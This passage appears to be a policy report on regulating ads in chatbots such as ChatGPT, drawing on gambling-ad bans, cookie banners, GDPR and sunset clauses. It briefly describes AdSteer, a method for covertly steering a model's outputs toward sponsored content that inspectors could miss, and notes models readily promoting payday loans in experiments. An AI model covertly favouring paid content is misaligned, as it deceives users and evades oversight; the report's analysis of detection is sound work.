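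*The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) used a large set of credit records and found that average credit scores fell by about 0.3% after a state legalized sports betting. In states where people could bet online, scores fell by about 1% and bankruptcies rose by roughly 28%. That is a large relative increase, but bankruptcy is rare. If 2 in 1,000 adults would otherwise go bankrupt in a year (an invented figure), it would mean about one more bankruptcy for every 1,800 adults.

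Two teams with different data found the same kind of harm, concentrated where betting was easiest. This is fairly strong evidence that legal online betting damages some people's finances, but weaker evidence about advertising, because betting apps, local ads and bonus offers all arrived together. National television ads also reached people in states where betting was still illegal. Comparing states with and without legal betting removes any effect those ads had in both, so it mainly measures the effect of being able to bet.

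### What advertising adds

Britain's coverage of the 2022 men's football World Cup helped separate the effect of gambling advertising from that of legal access. ITV showed some of the matches with gambling ads, and the BBC showed the rest without any. Researchers at the University of Sheffield followed 365 men in England aged 18 to 45 and found that they bet 16% to 24% more often during matches on ITV. Legal access can't explain the difference, because the men could bet legally on every match. However, the broadcasters had divided up the matches themselves, so the ITV games may have been more attractive to bet on.

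In an Australian experiment, a team that included the psychologist Philip Newall randomly selected some of 227 regular bettors and asked them to opt out of betting companies' direct marketing by email, text and app message. Over two weeks, this group spent 39% less on betting than those who kept receiving the messages. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they behaved or what they reported. The experiment is still the best evidence that gambling marketing changes behavior, but it only covers people who already had betting accounts.

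National figures suggest a smaller effect. Australian betting losses per person rose from A$231 in 2019–20 to A$410 in 2021–22, as advertising reached its peak, and then fell to A$398 by 2023–24. The Australian Government sees this as a preliminary sign that less advertising means less betting, but accepts that it does not prove causation. The pandemic is another likely reason for the earlier rise. Even if a cut of more than 60% in advertising spending caused the whole decline, it reduced losses by only about 3%, before adjusting for inflation.

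Researchers who modeled the reforms for the government predicted that a full advertising ban would reduce overall betting losses by 1.4% in its first year, and a partial ban by 0.8%. Under a full ban, losses among high-risk bettors would fall by A$120 million, or about 9%, while people with no gambling problems would bet slightly more. The model left out anyone who would quit betting or never start, so the long-term effect could be greater.

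Advertising therefore probably accounts for less of the harm than legal access does, so a government that restricts ads after opening a market should not expect harm to fall back to its level before the opening.

### Why the Dutch moved faster

The Dutch government controlled both licenses and advertising rules, and it could restrict ads by decree under its existing gambling law. In Australia, states and territories license betting companies, while the national government regulates broadcasting. The Northern Territory's regulator oversees much of the online industry, and campaigners have long accused it of being too close to the companies, according to SBC News' *Australia gets gambling reform bill over the line* (2026).

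Divided powers only partly explain the Australian delay. Most of the restrictions were in industry codes, and a policy brief from the Parliament of Australia noted that the government could have tightened the rules somewhat without a new law.

Licenses also make rules easier to enforce. In January 2023, within days of Ohio's market opening, the state's regulator moved to fine three large betting companies over ads that promised "free" or "risk-free" bets. It knew who the companies were, and they needed its approval to stay in business. But licenses are less useful for enforcement if the only serious penalty is to revoke them. CMS's *Netherlands issues first evaluation of online gambling rules* explained that the first official evaluation of the Dutch system recommended letting the regulator suspend a license without revoking it. The evaluation also recommended giving independent researchers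 access to players' data from different companies, which would help with the information problem.

Reform was harder in countries where sport and media had relied on gambling money for years. Dutch clubs also had gambling sponsors, but online companies had held licenses for less than two years when the ban began. Australian government officials estimated that a full ban would bring a net benefit of A$218 million a year, about twice the A$107 million for a partial ban. But they recommended the partial ban because they feared that broadcasters would cut local news and that sports leagues would spend less on community clubs. Their estimates left out both losses because nobody could quantify them.

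Yet betting ads brought in only 1.3% of Australian television's advertising revenue in 2024, down from 3.3% in 2022. A practice can evidently gain powerful defenders even when it supplies a small share of an industry's income. Opponents of the delay attributed it to the government's reliance on the same media companies to reach voters, an explanation that The Straight's *How politics and a proposed advertising ban took the oxygen out* considered partly justified.

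Officials also estimated that the partial ban would cost more to police than the full ban, at A$10 million a year compared with A$5 million, because it is simpler to check for any betting ad than to check each ad's time, place and audience.

Courts slowed some governments' efforts to restrict gambling ads and helped open the market in other countries. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the federal government could not ban broadcast ads for private casinos in Louisiana, where such casinos were legal, partly because federal law made so many exceptions for other casinos. A state that legalizes betting may therefore find it harder to ban betting ads later.

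### Unlicensed operators

Licensed companies warn that if they cannot advertise, gamblers will go to illegal websites, which pay no tax and offer little protection. The Dutch regulator partly sympathizes with this argument. In *Speech Ella Seijsener, namens de RvB, 4 juni 2026*, Seijsener (2026) acknowledged that the regulator had spoken out against a total ban and that people accused it of speaking for the industry as a result.

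The illegal market in the Netherlands is large. Licensed companies take 59% of online gambling revenue, according to *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026). Their share of players is probably higher, because people on illegal sites lose more on average. Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025) had earlier estimated that licensed companies' share of revenue fell sharply to about 50% in 2024.

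It is hard to say how much of that decline the advertising ban caused, because the Dutch government also introduced stricter deposit limits in 2024 and raised the gambling tax in 2025. Either change could drive heavy gamblers to illegal sites. Someone who wants to bet more than a licensed site allows has a reason to leave regardless of advertising. The warning deserves more weight when applied to a total ban, which would remove the last easy way for licensed companies to show new customers that they are legal.

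### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

OpenAI needed no license to start selling ads in ChatGPT, so governments have no license to suspend. A regulator that objects to how the ads work must either use general consumer and privacy law, which often means proving violations case by case, or wait for new legislation. In the test for acting or waiting, this lowers *s*, the chance that a later rule succeeds. Restricting chatbot advertising would therefore probably take longer than the Dutch reversal on gambling advertising did.

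Chatbot ads could also gain defenders as quickly as betting ads did. They already make up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than betting ads did of Australian television's advertising revenue. Free access to ChatGPT could be used to defend the ads, as local news and children's sport were in Australia, because nobody can value these public benefits precisely and few politicians want to endanger them.

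Illegal competitors are a smaller problem for chatbots than for gambling. Gambling ads help legal companies attract people who might otherwise use illegal sites, but few people choose a chatbot to see ads. A limit on ads could still push users toward less careful services if it made the free version of ChatGPT much worse.

The Dutch and Australian rules leave room for the kind of advertising chatbots sell. Both are strictest on ads that everyone sees, such as those on television or in stadiums, and more lenient where a company can choose its audience and let people opt out. This is a sensible way to protect children from betting ads, but it does much less for an adult with a gambling problem whose chatbot conversations reveal when they are short of money, because that person may never opt out.

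Even if governments don't license chatbots, they already license many of the companies that might advertise in them, including bookmakers and lenders. A gambling regulator could forbid its licensees to pay for recommendations inside a chatbot's answers, and punish any that did, without new powers over OpenAI. This would quickly cover some of the most dangerous products. It would not cover unlicensed sellers, or hotels and airlines, whose ads are less dangerous but far more common.

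## Which rules can be undone

If Australia repealed its new limits on betting ads, companies could buy airtime again within days. Sports clubs that had found other sponsors might take longer to go back, and few politicians would want to reopen an argument that lasted three years. Whether a government can undo a rule therefore depends on three things:

- *Repeal*: lawmakers or regulators have the power to end the rule, and someone has a strong enough reason to make them use it.
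- *Recoverable costs*: companies and users can get back what they spent on complying, or put it to another use.
- *Return of behavior*: once the rule ends, people and companies go back to acting roughly as they did before.

A rule can be easy to repeal even when its effects are hard to reverse. Suppose a country makes chatbot companies check users' ages before showing them ads, then repeals the rule after two years. The repeal takes one vote, but a company that spent $20 million on the checks (an invented figure) can't get the money back, and a small competitor that left the country because of the expense may never return.

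A *reversible intervention* is a rule that a government can easily repeal and whose effects then fade. In the earlier test for acting or waiting, *r* covered only the chance of repeal. Spending that can't be recovered and changes that outlast the rule add to the loss from acting early against a harmless practice.

### What a practice leaves behind

A decision not to regulate a practice can also be hard to undo. OpenAI could remove the ads below ChatGPT's answers within a day, but the data, models and habits built up around them would last longer.

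*Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to people's data when the ads stop. Two of the researchers opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X and paid for a month without ads. They then used their legal right in Europe to request the data each company held about them, and compared it with copies from before the switch.

Some of the files were used only for advertising. When the ads stopped, Instagram removed four of its seven, Facebook removed five of its twelve, and X removed none of its six. Instagram and Facebook kept the categories that advertisers use to target people, and X went on recording when the researchers installed or logged in to certain mobile apps. The study covered only two people's accounts, and outsiders can't check whether the copies were complete, so the companies may have kept more than Mousavi and colleagues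 found.

Removing people's conversations from a trained model is harder than deleting them from a company's files, because deleting the files does not change the model. The FTC has ordered some companies to destroy models built from improperly obtained data. In 2021, for example, it ordered a photo app's developer to destroy its face recognition models. A small company can replace a model that does one job, but the same order for ChatGPT's main model could require OpenAI to repeat a very expensive training run.

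The European Union may soon make such training easier. Under a position that member states agreed in October 2026, companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they had a "legitimate interest" (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many companies already rely on this argument, but its legal status is disputed. People would keep a right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but an objection protects them much less after the training than before it.

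There is less evidence about habits. In the Facebook experiment, people who left for four weeks used the site less afterwards, so even a short break can have a lasting effect on habits. Nobody has tested whether people who are used to shopping through ChatGPT would go back to comparing prices themselves.

A rule that wrongly restricts the use of data is easier to correct than one that wrongly allows it. If a rule stops a company from using conversations to target ads, the company can start the day after the rule is repealed, having lost some revenue. If the company has already built profiles and shared them with other services, no later rule can reliably bring them back.

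### Subliminal advertising

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed advertising messages on a cinema screen too briefly for the audience to notice. They appeared every five seconds, for 1/3,000 of a second each, according to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*. He claimed that this "subliminal advertising" had sharply increased sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola.

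In November 1957, the national association of American broadcasters asked its 300 member stations not to use subliminal advertising while it reviewed the matter, partly because it feared that the public would stop trusting advertisers, according to *The Subliminal*. The association and the television networks banned the technique in June 1958. Later that year, a panel of psychologists found no visible danger to the public and doubted that the technique would ever work, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*.

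Vicary conceded in 1962 that he had collected too little data to be meaningful. According to *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, an account from the 4A's, the trade association of US advertising agencies, he eventually admitted making up the results.

Restrictions on subliminal ads outlasted the evidence for restricting them. Congress never outlawed the ads, but the Federal Communications Commission declared that knowingly broadcasting them was against the public interest, which could make it harder for a station to renew its license. Australia and Britain banned them, according to Esquire Middle East's *How those dastardly ad types get you*, and the British ban was still in force almost sixty years later, according to Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015). The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause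 significant harm.

Governments acted on a false alarm and never reversed their rules, but this has hardly mattered because advertisers lose nothing by giving up a technique that doesn't work. The Straight Dope suggests that this is why the industry was so willing to denounce the technique.

In the earlier test, a government that could easily stop a practice later (s = 0.9) but would struggle to repeal an early rule (r = 0.2) needed a probability of harm above 0.75 to justify acting. That threshold applies when society loses 1 unit in each period from a ban on a harmless practice. If the loss is only 0.05, the threshold falls to about 0.13, even though the rule is just as hard to repeal.

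A ban on secretly paid chatbot recommendations would have some of the same protection against error. If the payments had no effect on what people bought, advertisers would have little reason to make them, so a ban would do little harm. The comparison is imperfect because a paid recommendation could lead someone to a product they like.

The rules against subliminal advertising also continued to place little burden on advertisers because they were narrow. A ban on all advertising that influences people without their noticing could have covered background music and flattering camera angles, and every advertiser would have had to guess what was legal. A ban on "manipulative" chatbot ads would raise the same problem.

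### Labels on search results

In 2002 FTC staff wrote to US search engines about clearly separating paid results from the rest. Engle (2013), the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, explained in a later letter that this was guidance on an existing law against deceptive practices. To punish a company, the FTC would still have had to show that the company's results page deceived people.

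Search engines complied at first. But in June 2013 the FTC wrote to them again after observing "a decline in compliance", according to Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After "Decline In Compliance"*. The shading behind the ads had become much fainter and the label text smaller. Phone screens may have made the ads even harder to recognize, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*. The FTC gave more detailed advice on labels and visual cues, and repeated that failing to distinguish ads clearly could be deceptive.

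Nobody had repealed the guidance in those eleven years, but the search engines had weakened its effect by changing their designs. They had a reason to do so, since people who don't recognize an ad may be more likely to click on it. This suggests a risk beyond the one economists worry about, which is that governments will find it too hard to remove a mistaken rule. Companies may also be able to weaken a useful rule too easily.

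A rule for chatbots could require a result instead of a particular label. For example, companies could have to show every year that at least 80% of a random sample of users can tell which parts of the screen are paid. If a company made its label fainter, its score would fall. Even labels that stayed prominent might protect people only slightly from promotion within answers, since labels did little to reduce persuasion in the e-book experiment.

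### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognize them later. Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get consent before storing most cookies that aren't necessary for the service. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightened the definition of consent in 2018, so that refusing should be as easy as accepting. Websites responded with consent banners, which have "left the internet plastered" with pop-ups, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Weighs Taking Down Cookie Consent Banners on Websites* (2025).

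Websites were slow to give people a fair choice about cookies. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived pages to study 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. It found that the compliance rate, measured by whether banners had a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024.

Compliance was higher where regulators had been more active. In December 2021 the French regulator penalized Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, and Google then changed its banners across the EU. A new industry had formed to supply websites with banners, but Dimova and colleagues found that these suppliers responded little to regulators. Among the five most common products, one included a reject button on 55% of pages and another on 13%.

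Cookie banners may provide some protection. Popular websites without one connect to 26.3% more trackers on average than those with one, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), though websites that obey one privacy rule may be more careful in general. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) found that tracking cookies can remain in use even after a visitor rejects them. The European Commission concedes in its *Digital Package* that people often click any button just to reach the site, and calls this "not a real choice".

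Reformers have tried to replace the cookie rule for almost a decade. The Commission proposed a new law in 2017 and withdrew it in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025). In *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025), the campaign group European Digital Rights blamed industry lobbying and some member states.

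In November 2025 the European Commission tried again, proposing that people could refuse all cookies with one click and that websites would have to respect that choice for at least six months. People could also set their preferences once, for example in their browser, and websites would have to follow them. The Commission estimated that these changes would save businesses more than €800 million a year, or nearly €2 for each EU resident.

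Google asked lawmakers to delete the browser setting, calling it a "proven-failed architecture" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*). Germany and France also objected, and by June 2026 a leaked draft had dropped the idea (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*). Dachwitz adds that an earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, failed because the advertising industry ignored it. The new signal would have been binding, which makes Google's argument less convincing. Other critics feared that browser makers would become gatekeepers and that European businesses would have to spend more on advertising (Euronews, 2026).

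On 21 October, the member states announced their own position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the consent rule but exempts cookies for purposes such as measuring audiences or keeping a device secure. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* warns that companies could interpret such exemptions too broadly. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Final negotiations follow, so the rule will be at least 17 years old before it changes.

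Part of the reason is that a banner takes each person only a few seconds, so few people will campaign against it, while companies that earn money from tracking have a lot at stake in the details of any replacement. The critics also disagree about what should replace it. Businesses want fewer requests for consent, and privacy groups want refusals that companies can't ignore. A rule that slightly annoys almost everyone can therefore be harder to repeal than one that costs a single company a lot of money.

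A law that made ChatGPT ask for consent before every ad-supported chat could turn out the same way. A better design would turn off the use of past conversations for ads by default and let people turn it on in their settings, so most users would never see a consent banner.

### Whether privacy law favors large companies

If a rule drives small companies out of a market, repealing it may not bring them back. The GDPR is a useful test case because economists have studied how it affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, analytics and other services.

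Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked these suppliers on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small ones. Market concentration rose by 17%, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Google and Facebook gained most in relative terms.

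The changes faded across the market as a whole by the end of 2018, but persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinized most. Johnson and colleagues provide good evidence that the GDPR gave large companies an advantage, but much weaker evidence that the advantage was permanent market-wide.

Findings on the wider economic costs are mixed. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) reviews a study that found 12% fewer page views and 13% less online sales revenue. Another study found that EU publishers reduced cookie-based tracking by 27.4% without a significant effect on how much people used their sites or how much content they offered.

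*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the GDPR reduced technology companies' profits by about 2.1%, with smaller companies bearing a disproportionate share of the burden. It also notes that such estimates rely on company accounts, which record the cost of complying but not the value of privacy to users. They can therefore show who bears the cost of a privacy law, but not whether its benefits justify that cost.

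One response is to apply lighter rules to small companies. In the economic model in *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024), users do better when the law bans large platforms from sharing user data but lets small ones share a limited amount than under a uniform rule, which hurts small platforms too much.

For chatbot ads, it makes sense to exempt small companies from paperwork such as public archives and annual reports. It makes less sense to exempt them from rules on hidden payments, because a customer steered to an overpriced ticket loses as much money on a small travel site as on a large one.

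### Grading the candidate rules

The table shows grades for eight possible rules on chatbot ads. "Cost if mistaken" is what society would lose under a rule if the practice it covers turned out to be harmless. The grades are judgments based on the evidence so far, and those for ease of repeal are the least certain.

| Rule | Cost if mistaken | Ease of repeal | Protection | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
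| Record-keeping and researcher access | Low | High | Indirect | Produces evidence for later decisions, but stored chats create a privacy risk |
| Public ad archive | Low | High | Low | Shows who advertised what, but misses influence inside answers |
| Labels | Low | Medium | Low to medium | Cheap, but companies can let them fade and users may not understand them |
| No ads to minors | Low to medium | Low | Medium | Age checks make mistakes, and few politicians would vote to bring the ads back |
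| No ads in sensitive conversations | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high | Helps people when they are most vulnerable, if the company detects those conversations |
| Limits on using conversation data | Medium | High | High | Stops profiles from building up, but makes ads less relevant and less profitable |
| Ban on in-answer promotion | Low | Medium | High | Threatens little existing revenue, but violations are hard to detect |
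| Ban on all ads | High | Medium | High | Removes all of these harms, along with the money that helps pay for free access |

*Record-keeping and researcher access* would do little for users at first but would make every other decision easier. The government could require companies to keep a record for two years of each ad they showed, why their system chose it, and any instructions to favor a sponsor. Researchers could analyze the records on a secure computer without taking copies away. If the records showed nothing worrying, the government could end the requirement and companies could delete the records.

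A *public archive* is even less of a burden, because ads are already public in a sense. The EU requires the largest online platforms to keep one showing who paid for each ad and whom it targeted. But an archive of ChatGPT ads would not include the conversations around them, so nobody could use it to discover that an ad for a payday loan had appeared below a plea for help with rent.

A ban on ads to minors would be politically hard to repeal. It would also be hard to adjust, as Congress's failure to change COPPA's age limit suggests. This matters less if the rule imposes little burden, but a strict version could require every adult to prove their age. If companies had to collect millions of identity documents to comply, that would create a new privacy risk.

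A ban on ads in sensitive conversations raises a similar problem, because a company has to detect grief or debt in a conversation to keep ads out of it. The rule should therefore bar the company from using that classification for anything else, and it should also cover the user's later chats.

The cost of *limits on using conversation data* depends on how strict they are. A moderate version would let ChatGPT match an ad to the current question but not to past chats, and would stop companies from using chats to target ads on other services. Someone asking about tents could still see an ad for tents. OpenAI would lose some revenue, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

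A *ban on in-answer promotion* seems likely to cost companies little revenue in 2026, because OpenAI says it sells none. It would cost more if companies came to rely on that revenue. To enforce the ban, regulators would need access to contracts and the model's instructions, and a way to test for influence introduced during training. The ban is therefore much stronger when companies must also keep records.

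A ban on all ads would have a powerful lobby for repeal, including chatbot companies, advertisers and users who had lost free features. That makes it easier to reverse than a rule that costs little and that nobody notices. But there would be less evidence to justify reversing it, because a ban limits what people can learn about the ads.

### Rules that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A deadlock in parliament therefore ends the rule, whereas it would keep an ordinary rule in force. If the cookie rule had contained a sunset clause, it would have expired during the long dispute over its replacement, removing the banners and whatever protection they gave.

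Temporary laws often last a long time. In 1842 Britain's prime minister, Robert Peel, reintroduced income tax for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before they lapsed in March 2020.

Others end on time or soon afterwards. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapsed in September 2004, ten years after it took effect, because Congress did not renew it. The EU introduced its COVID-19 certificate for one year in July 2021, extended it once, and let it lapse in June 2023.

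These are well-known examples, so they cannot show what share of temporary laws lapse. Governments kept the laws they had come to rely on for money or investigations, while the weapons ban had determined opponents and the certificate had lost its purpose. A rule on chatbot ads would be more like the weapons ban. Few officials would depend on it and a rich industry would want it gone, so it could easily lapse even if it worked.

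The earlier test can include a sunset clause. Let *q* be the chance that lawmakers renew the rule after learning that the practice is harmful. If the practice is harmless, *r* is now the chance that they let the rule lapse. The government should adopt an expiring rule if:

p·h·[1 + (q − s)T] > (1 − p)·b·[1 + (1 − r)T]

The left side is the harm that the expiring rule would prevent compared with waiting. As before, let h be 1.5, b be 1 and T be 10, and suppose a new rule would have only a 30% chance of stopping the practice later (s = 0.3). The result depends on how lawmakers behave at the expiry date:

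| Behavior at the expiry date | q | r | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually renew a useful rule and drop a needless one | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Find renewal as hard as passing a new rule | 0.3 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Always renew | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

For comparison, the threshold for a permanent rule that the government would rarely repeal (r = 0.2) was 0.43. A sunset clause therefore helps a great deal if lawmakers respond to evidence, hardly at all if renewal is as difficult as passing a new law, and not at all if lawmakers renew out of habit.

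### Reviews and trials

A *scheduled review* requires someone to examine the evidence by a set date but leaves the rule in force. This avoids an accidental lapse, but a government can ignore the findings. The GDPR requires the European Commission to report on the law every four years. The Commission reported in 2020 and 2024 but proposed no major changes to the law itself until 2025.

Colorado passed a law in 1976 under which state agencies close unless the legislature renews them after a review. More than thirty states adopted similar laws within a few years, but some later gave them up, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. A regulator with many small rules on chatbot ads could face the same burden, so it would do better to review the expensive rules carefully than to review them all.

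A *regulatory trial* applies a rule for a limited time or to a limited group to learn from it. Stockholm ran one from January to July 2006, charging cars to enter the city center. Traffic across the center's boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the charge stopped. Residents could therefore compare the city with and without the charge before voting on it that September. A majority in the city voted in favor, and the charge came back in 2007.

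The Stockholm charge passed two of the tests for reversibility, since it ended on schedule and most drivers went back to their old routes. But if voters had rejected the charge, the money spent on cameras and computer systems would have been lost. A trial of chatbot rules would need less equipment, because OpenAI can change what appears on the screen for only some users.

A regulator could require OpenAI to test three ad labels, showing each to a separate group of 10,000 randomly chosen users and asking them which items were paid. If about half the users recognized the ads, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 percentage points between two labels, so a difference of 2 points would be fairly convincing. The regulator could then require the best label for everyone and repeat the trial when ChatGPT's design changed.

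Trials like Stockholm's test a restriction, whereas most regulatory sandboxes relax existing rules so that companies can test new products. A company could use a sandbox, for example, to try an advertising format that the law otherwise restricts. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide sandbox for AI from 2028.

Like the short experiments on chatbots, trials can't show the effects of years of advertising. Users and companies may also behave differently when they know a rule is temporary.

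### Whether companies would wait for the rule to end

An expiry date gives companies a reason to wait out the rule. If a rule on chatbot ads lasts three years, a company might comply as cheaply as possible and work to prevent its renewal. It might also behave unusually well during those years to make the rule look unnecessary. Officials in Australia had a similar worry when betting companies cut their advertising under threat of a ban. Meanwhile, the company's other advertising could keep growing, which would give it more money and more allies by the time of the vote on renewal.

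The objection is strongest for rules that require a large investment. A company has little reason to build a good age-check system if it expects the rule requiring one to end. The objection is weaker for rules about daily conduct. If a law bars paid recommendations inside answers for three years, users are protected for those three years, even if the company hopes to resume the practice afterwards. The company would also have had that time to find other revenue, which could make the rule easier to renew.

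Lawmakers can also discourage a company from withholding evidence while it waits for a rule to expire. The law could extend the rule automatically unless the company has given researchers the data they need to judge its effects. It could also let a regulator renew the rule after a public hearing, so that supporters would not have to win a new vote in parliament against an industry that has since grown.

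With automatic extension, a regulator that likes the rule could keep it in force by repeatedly asking for more data. To prevent this, the law would have to list the required data in advance and let a court or an independent panel decide whether the company had supplied it. It could also limit the number of extensions, so that the rule ended after, say, six years unless parliament voted to keep it.

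## Which signals justify acting

A government that waits to regulate chatbot ads needs to know what evidence would justify acting. Most new facts will be ambiguous. For example, OpenAI has already loosened some of its advertising rules, which could be a warning sign or the normal growth of a new business.

A *signal* is an observable fact that changes the estimated probability or size of harm, or the chance of acting later. It is weaker than proof, which settles a question so well that more evidence would hardly matter. A *trigger* is a signal that a government has tied in advance to a stated response.

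Suppose researchers find that ChatGPT has recommended a hotel chain more often since the chain began advertising. That would be a signal of paid influence. A contract in which the chain pays for recommendations would come close to proof. If a law suspended a company's travel ads whenever an audit found such a shift, the finding would also be a trigger.

### What makes a signal useful

A signal is most useful if it appears before the practice is entrenched, outsiders can check it, and companies cannot easily suppress it. Few signals do well on all three. Job listings, for instance, are early and public, and Digiday found OpenAI hiring engineers to build ad formats. But the listings also included privacy and safety work, so they were weak evidence of whether the ads would be harmful.

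The table grades seven candidates. The grades are judgments based on what is known about ChatGPT's ads.

| Signal | Appears early | Outsiders can check it | Hard to suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid influence moving into answers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Safeguards being relaxed | High | High for written rules, low for enforcement | Medium |
| Growing dependence on ad revenue | Medium | Low | Medium |
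| Ads in sensitive conversations | High | Medium | Medium |
| Unequal delivery | High | Medium | Medium |
| Internal documents showing known harm | Low | Low | Low |
| Refusal of access to researchers | High | High | High |

A company's refusal to give access gets the best grades, but it is weak evidence of harm because companies with harmless products often refuse too. So a government also has to ask how much more likely a signal is when a practice is harmful than when it is harmless.

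### How far a signal should move the estimate

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a practice is harmful. Out of 100 such practices, 10 would be harmful and 90 harmless. If a signal appears in 6 of the harmful ones (60%) and 18 of the harmless ones (20%), it is three times as likely to appear when a practice is harmful. Of the 24 practices that show the signal, 6 (25%) are harmful.

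The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the signal is if the practice is harmful than if it isn't. Here it is 3. A 10% chance that the practice is harmful means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 1 to 3, or a 25% chance.

In the earlier test for acting or waiting, when a practice was hard to stop, a government needed a probability above 0.14 to justify an easily repealed rule and above 0.43 to justify one that was hard to repeal. This signal is therefore enough to justify only the easily repealed rule. From a starting probability of 0.10, reaching the lower threshold would take a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and reaching the higher one would take a ratio of almost 7.

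The starting estimate matters too. Someone who began at 0.05 would end up just below 0.14 after seeing the same signal.

Two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50 and justify either rule. But signals are often not independent. For example, ten news stories about the same leaked memo should count as one signal.

The absence of a signal can also be informative. In the example, 76 practices do not show the signal and only 4 of those are harmful, so the probability of harm falls to about 5%. That reassurance disappears if companies can hide the signal. If they hid it in 4 of the 6 harmful cases that show it, it would appear in 20% of both harmful and harmless practices, and the government would learn nothing from its presence or absence.

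### Paid influence in answers

Paid influence would be an especially serious signal because OpenAI has promised to keep it out of ChatGPT's answers, and because people rarely noticed it in experiments. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) recorded the official positions of several AI companies in May 2026, including Anthropic's promise to keep unsolicited product placements out of Claude. Outsiders can use this record to notice if a company quietly withdraws a statement.

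OpenAI holds the best evidence, including its contracts and the instructions it gives the model. Outsiders can only test ChatGPT's answers. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a hotel chain in 10% of relevant answers before the chain advertises and 14% afterwards, while the rate for similar chains that do not advertise rises from 10% to 13%. Advertising would then explain about one percentage point of the four-point increase.

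Without such a comparison, false alarms are likely. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, analyzed 206,412 ChatGPT responses and found that the average number of citations per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 starting on 1 December 2025. It interpreted the increase as preparation for ads, which OpenAI announced 46 days later. But an improvement to ChatGPT's search would also add citations, and the timing can't show which explanation is right.

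An answer can also promote a product without anyone paying OpenAI. For example, an AI agent might repeat a commission link from an outside tool, like those described in *Ads for Agents*.

Real influence on a model's answers, however, could begin with little warning. *AdSteer* (2026) presents a method for inserting ads into text as a model writes it. A language model scores the possible next words before choosing one, and the method changes those scores to favor sponsored content. A separate controller turns this steering on and off. Inspectors could miss it if they checked only the model's training data and instructions, so they would also need to examine the software that runs the model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI uses such a method. If a company did, switching it off would be easier than retraining a model.

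New ad formats are a less clear signal. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Smartly was helping to build a conversational ad format that imitates a chat with ChatGPT. A clearly labeled sales agent would not mean that ChatGPT's own advice was for sale, but users might find it hard to tell the agent's pitch from that advice.

### How OpenAI's advertising rules changed

In February, OpenAI promised to keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. It first published detailed ad policies in March and had revised them seven times by November. The main changes to its rules and ad formats were:

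| Month in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Ads are no longer blocked by default when people seek medical, legal or financial advice |
| July | The policy specifies which US health and finance advertisers may be approved, and adds general rules for advertisers |
| August | Lawyers may advertise legal services in the United States |
| September | OpenAI may refuse ads that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
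| October | OpenAI announces a visual ad format |
| November | The policy gives more detail on which conversations are unsuitable for ads |

In February, OpenAI described a limit on ads that covered whole subjects. The most important change came in April, when the limit began to depend more on the user's situation. Someone comparing dental insurance may see an insurer's ad, but someone describing a frightening diagnosis should not. Under the November version of the policy, ads may still appear after a passing mention of a sensitive matter, and presenting a real problem as fiction does not automatically allow them.

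OpenAI has separate rules on who may advertise. It can approve US hospitals, health insurers, credit card companies and personal lenders case by case, but it bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair. The policy does not name payday loans, so it is unclear whether a payday lender could qualify as a personal lender. This gap is significant because most models readily promoted payday loans in experiments.

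OpenAI's advertising rules can change within weeks. Southern reported that the 10 August version still banned ads for legal services, but OpenAI allowed them in the United States before the end of the month. Southern also noticed that OpenAI had updated its February announcement three times without correcting the outdated statement about regulated topics.

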